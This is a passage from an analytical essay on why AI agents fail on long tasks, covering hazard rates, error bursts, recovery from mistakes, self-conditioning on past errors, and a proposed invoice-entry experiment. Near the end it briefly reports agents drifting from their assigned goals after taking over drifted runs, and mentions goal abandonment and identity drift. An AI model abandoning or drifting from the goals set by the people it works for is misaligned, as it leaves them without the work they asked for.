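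Zhao replies that these curves compare different tasks, so they cannot show how the hazard changes within a task. In the invented example below, the hazard is constant within every task. Half of the tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
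| 15 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |

If all tasks had the same constant hazard, a 45% success rate at one hour would become 20% at two hours. Here it falls only to 36%, because by then nearly all the successes come from easy tasks. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the hazard was falling.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard rises during a task. In this example, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 36% of the time, as often as one run of a two-hour task. This equality holds whenever the hazard is constant within each task and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If the hazard rises during a task, two one-hour runs will both succeed more often than one two-hour run does, because failure is more likely in the second hour of the longer task than in the first.

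Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of two data releases, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models. In the newer release, they did so for three of the five strong models that allowed the most careful comparison, but for none of ten models when Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed while being timed.

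Even a clear result could mean either that the agent becomes more error-prone as it works or that tasks that take people longer are disproportionately hard for agents from the start. METR's data cannot separate these explanations because no task appears at more than one length. The test also assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent. The constant-hazard model therefore remains possible, but the fit of a success curve is poor evidence for or against it.

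### Whether one mistake makes another more likely

Step-by-step labels show more directly how errors follow one another. Rahman and colleagues calculated how often agents made a mistake right after a correct step and right after a wrong one. The first two rows below give their rates, the next three are calculated from those rates, and the last comes from their counts of labelled runs.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
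|---|---|---|
| Step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average length of a burst of wrong steps | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Chance of no wrong step in a run of average length | 43% (28 steps) | 17% (33 steps) |
| Chance of no wrong step in 100 steps | 5% | 0.4% |
| Actual share of runs with no wrong step | 54% | 55% |

The 43% is 0.97 raised to the 28th power, since every step in an error-free run follows a correct one. A burst ends when the agent gets a step right. In software engineering, this happens after 59.6% of wrong steps, so bursts last 1/0.596, or about 1.7 steps, on average.

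Mistakes are clearly not independent, but this alone does not make long runs different in kind from short ones. If the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the previous step was right, then in software engineering the first step is wrong 3.0% of the time, the second 4.1% and the third 4.5%. From about the fifth step, the rate stays at 4.8%, so a mistake is no more likely at step 200 than at step 10, even though mistakes come in bursts.

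When mistakes come in bursts, more long runs can be flawless because the same number of mistakes falls in fewer runs. If mistakes were independent and 4.8% of steps were wrong, only 25% of 28-step runs would contain no mistakes, compared with 43% here.

Differences in difficulty between runs could also produce the pattern without any mistake causing another. Suppose 90% of runs are easy, with 1% of steps wrong, and 10% are hard, with 40% wrong, and that steps within each run are independent. Across all runs, a step is wrong about 3.5% of the time after a correct step and 33% of the time after a wrong one, because most wrong steps occur in hard runs.

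The last row of the table suggests that something like this happened in computer use. If all runs had the same error rates, about 17% of average-length runs would be free of mistakes, but 55% of the actual runs were. Differences in length explain part of the gap, because shorter runs have fewer chances for a mistake. The rest probably reflects differences between tasks and between agents. The jump from 5.3% to 58.1% therefore does not measure how much harm one mistake does.

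### How often agents recover

The premise that agents rarely repair their mistakes holds for computer use but not for software engineering. Rahman and colleagues found that agents that had made a mistake still solved the task in 72% of software-engineering runs and 19% of computer-use runs. They attribute the difference to feedback. A coding agent can detect a mistake from a failing test and confirm the repair with a passing one, whereas a terminal task may offer neither signal.

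Noticing the mistake made almost no difference to recovery. In software engineering, agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they had noticed. In computer use, they recovered in 18% of runs when they had noticed and 16% when they had not. Rahman and colleagues describe these findings as directional because the samples are smaller than those behind their main results.

Success declines less with task length when agents often recover from their mistakes. If agents solved every task in which they made no mistakes and 72% of the others, regardless of length, their success rate would never fall below 72%. Recovery probably becomes harder in longer runs, which contain more mistakes to repair, but the formula $p^n$ would still greatly underestimate the success of agents that get reliable feedback. A benchmark could therefore show a steep decline with length mainly because its environment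 gives poor feedback.

### What changes over the course of a run

The share of mistakes that are root faults falls from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, but agents could still be making just as many root faults later on. Suppose they make 58 in each third across a set of runs. If the total number of mistakes rises from 100 in the first third to 149 in the last because earlier mistakes cause further ones, the share of root faults falls from 58% to 39%. Rahman and colleagues do find more mistakes in each successive third.

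The simple model of bursts would not produce such a steady fall, because in that model a mistake affects only the next step. Real mistakes can have delayed effects. For example, an agent that saves a faulty settings file may work correctly for 20 steps until a program reads the file. Late steps can therefore be more likely to fail than early ones, even if the agent is no more likely to make a mistake.

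This is accumulation in a stronger sense than $p^n$ describes, but it still supports the view that long runs fail because of ordinary errors. The agent could have written the same faulty file in a short run, where there would have been less time for it to affect later work.

The mix of mistakes also changes little over a run. Faulty actions make up 41%, 48% and 45% of mistakes in the first, middle and last thirds, while memory faults stay rare. Rahman and colleagues infer that the dominant kinds of failure do not depend on run length, but comparing 20-step runs with 200-step runs might give a different result.

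The 43% of failed runs without a decisive mistake are the hardest to explain as accumulated short-task error. If annotators labelled every step in a run "correct", its failure cannot be an accumulation of labelled errors. Such a run may contain many weaknesses, each too minor to count as an error, or the agent may have left out a necessary step, which annotators can easily miss when they judge only the steps it took.

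Failures with no decisive mistake also occur in short runs. They made up 28% of failures in scientific analysis, where runs averaged only ten steps. The shares were higher in software engineering and computer use, which might be because the runs were longer or because the tasks were different. Comparing short and long runs within one domain would better test whether run length affects the share.

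### Models that learn from their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of common words paired with numbers. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

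The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. An early addition error therefore did not automatically count against later turns. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on.

Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. Models might do worse with longer histories, whatever the histories contain, or they might make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones ("self-conditioning"). To separate the two, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with prepared ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

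Length and earlier errors each reduced accuracy. At turn 100, accuracy was below its starting level even when every earlier answer was correct. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, and since the number of turns was the same in each case, the errors must have caused the extra fall.

This is better evidence than TRAVERSE's step-to-step rates, because the researchers chose the errors themselves, so difficult tasks could not have caused them. It fits the trading experiments, in which agents seemed to copy their own earlier behaviour. It also shows that past errors can do harm just by remaining in the context, without leaving a broken file or a wrong setting.

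However, self-conditioning cannot explain why a model fails to complete a long task flawlessly, because the model has no mistakes of its own to imitate until it makes the first one. Any decline in accuracy before that first mistake must have another cause, such as the length of the history. After that, self-conditioning makes a second mistake more likely and recovery harder.

Earlier errors can also lead to later ones in a short run. An agent that gets its first three steps wrong could be more likely to get the fourth wrong too. Longer runs give this effect more time to build, so error rates from short tests will tend to underestimate the number of mistakes in long ones. The effect of length when the history contains no errors is closer to a distinct cause of long-run failure, because it cannot be as strong in a short run.

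Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They reread annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% of those on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) resembled it. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the main experiment. They include cases where an agent repeated an unsuccessful action, which it may have done for lack of a better idea rather than because it was copying itself.

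### Whether a sudden drop needs a special cause

Results from HORIZON, which lengthens tasks in controlled increments, are another possible objection to a constant error rate. Wang and colleagues report that success stayed fairly stable or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. Under $p^n$, each additional step reduces success by the same proportion, so success should not hold steady and then collapse.

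But an agent that can repair only a limited number of mistakes would show the same kind of drop even if its error rate stayed constant. Suppose an agent gets 3% of steps wrong, its mistakes are independent, and it can recover from at most two per task. It would complete 98% of 20-step tasks, 81% of 50-step tasks, 42% of 100-step tasks and 6% of 200-step tasks.

How sharply success falls may also depend on how the researchers built the tasks. One extension can add more steps than another, so equal distances on the graph may not represent equal increases in task length. The robot results don't show a stable period, since success fell steeply at the first extension.

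Each set of longer tasks also includes the shorter tasks from the previous level. This keeps the task family the same, but success on the shorter tasks can hide how badly an agent does on the new ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline partly to small error rates compounding over dependent steps, so their results do not clearly favour a cause specific to long tasks.

### Which effects shrink in newer models

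Larger models handle length alone better. Sinha and colleagues found that models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when all earlier answers were correct. Their accuracy still fell when earlier answers were wrong, so making models bigger did not remove self-conditioning.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, in "thinking" mode, were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors had no effect. Removing older turns from the context also helped models without this mode, but only because the task did not require those turns, whereas an agent repairing software might need them.

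Asking models to check themselves worked less well. Gemma 3 models improved in early turns but then filled their context windows with repeated checks. Checking also adds steps that can go wrong, and some Qwen3 thinking models made new arithmetic mistakes in those steps.

Agents built on 2026 models that reason before acting may therefore suffer less from both effects, although the tests included no model newer than GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. This single-turn result is weak evidence of how an agent would perform over thousands of separate turns.

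Some effects of history persist in newer models. Several of the models in Menon and colleagues' 2026 study resisted pressure to change goals but drifted from their goals when they took over a run that had already drifted. Reasoning also can't undo every consequence of a mistake. A model may be able to ignore a wrong answer in its context, but it can't recover a file after deleting the only copy. I expect these lasting consequences to shrink more slowly than self-conditioning does.

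### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Luo and colleagues came fairly close to varying length alone by giving GLM-4.5 different step limits on the same tasks. On the letter grid, its average score rose to 7.30 at 125 steps and then fell to 6.56 at 150, though with 32 runs per setting, this small fall could be due to chance. In a genetics simulation, it scored best with the smallest limit, 25 steps. More steps did not reliably help, but length was not the only difference, because the longer runs also contained more of the agent's own mistakes.

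A better experiment would give agents the same step after histories that differ in both length and content. For example, an agent could enter invoices into a company's accounts. The test would always be the same invoice, with the relevant discount rule repeated immediately before it so that the agent did not have to search for the rule. The researchers would vary what came before:

| Earlier invoices | State of the accounts at the test | What more mistakes on the test invoice would suggest |
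|---|---|---|
| 10, all correct | Correct | This is the baseline |
| 500, all correct | Correct | A long history does harm by itself |
| 10, of which 20% are wrong | Researchers have corrected them | Seeing past mistakes does harm even in a short run |
| 500, of which 20% are wrong | Researchers have corrected them | Seeing past mistakes does more harm in a long run, if the increase is larger than after 10 |
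| 500, of which 20% are wrong | Still wrong | Mistakes also spread through the accounts, if the error rate is higher than after correction |

If long-horizon failure is only accumulated short-task error, an agent should be as accurate after 500 correct invoices as after 10. More mistakes after 500 would contradict that view, because only the length of the history would have changed. The earlier invoices must be correct for this test, since further mistakes caused by errors left in the accounts are consistent with the view.

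The experiment would need about 750 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the error rate from 3% to 6% at the usual 5% significance level. This is feasible because researchers could prepare the histories in advance, as Sinha and colleagues did, and have the agent perform only the final step.

Prepared histories would not contain the agent's own reasoning, so the researchers should also let some agents complete the whole task. Zhao proposes running the same task repeatedly at several lengths, with each shorter version forming the beginning of the longer one, and deliberately adding errors. That would show whether results from the single test step also hold in complete runs. It could also reveal goal abandonment or identity drift, which could hardly appear over a single invoice.
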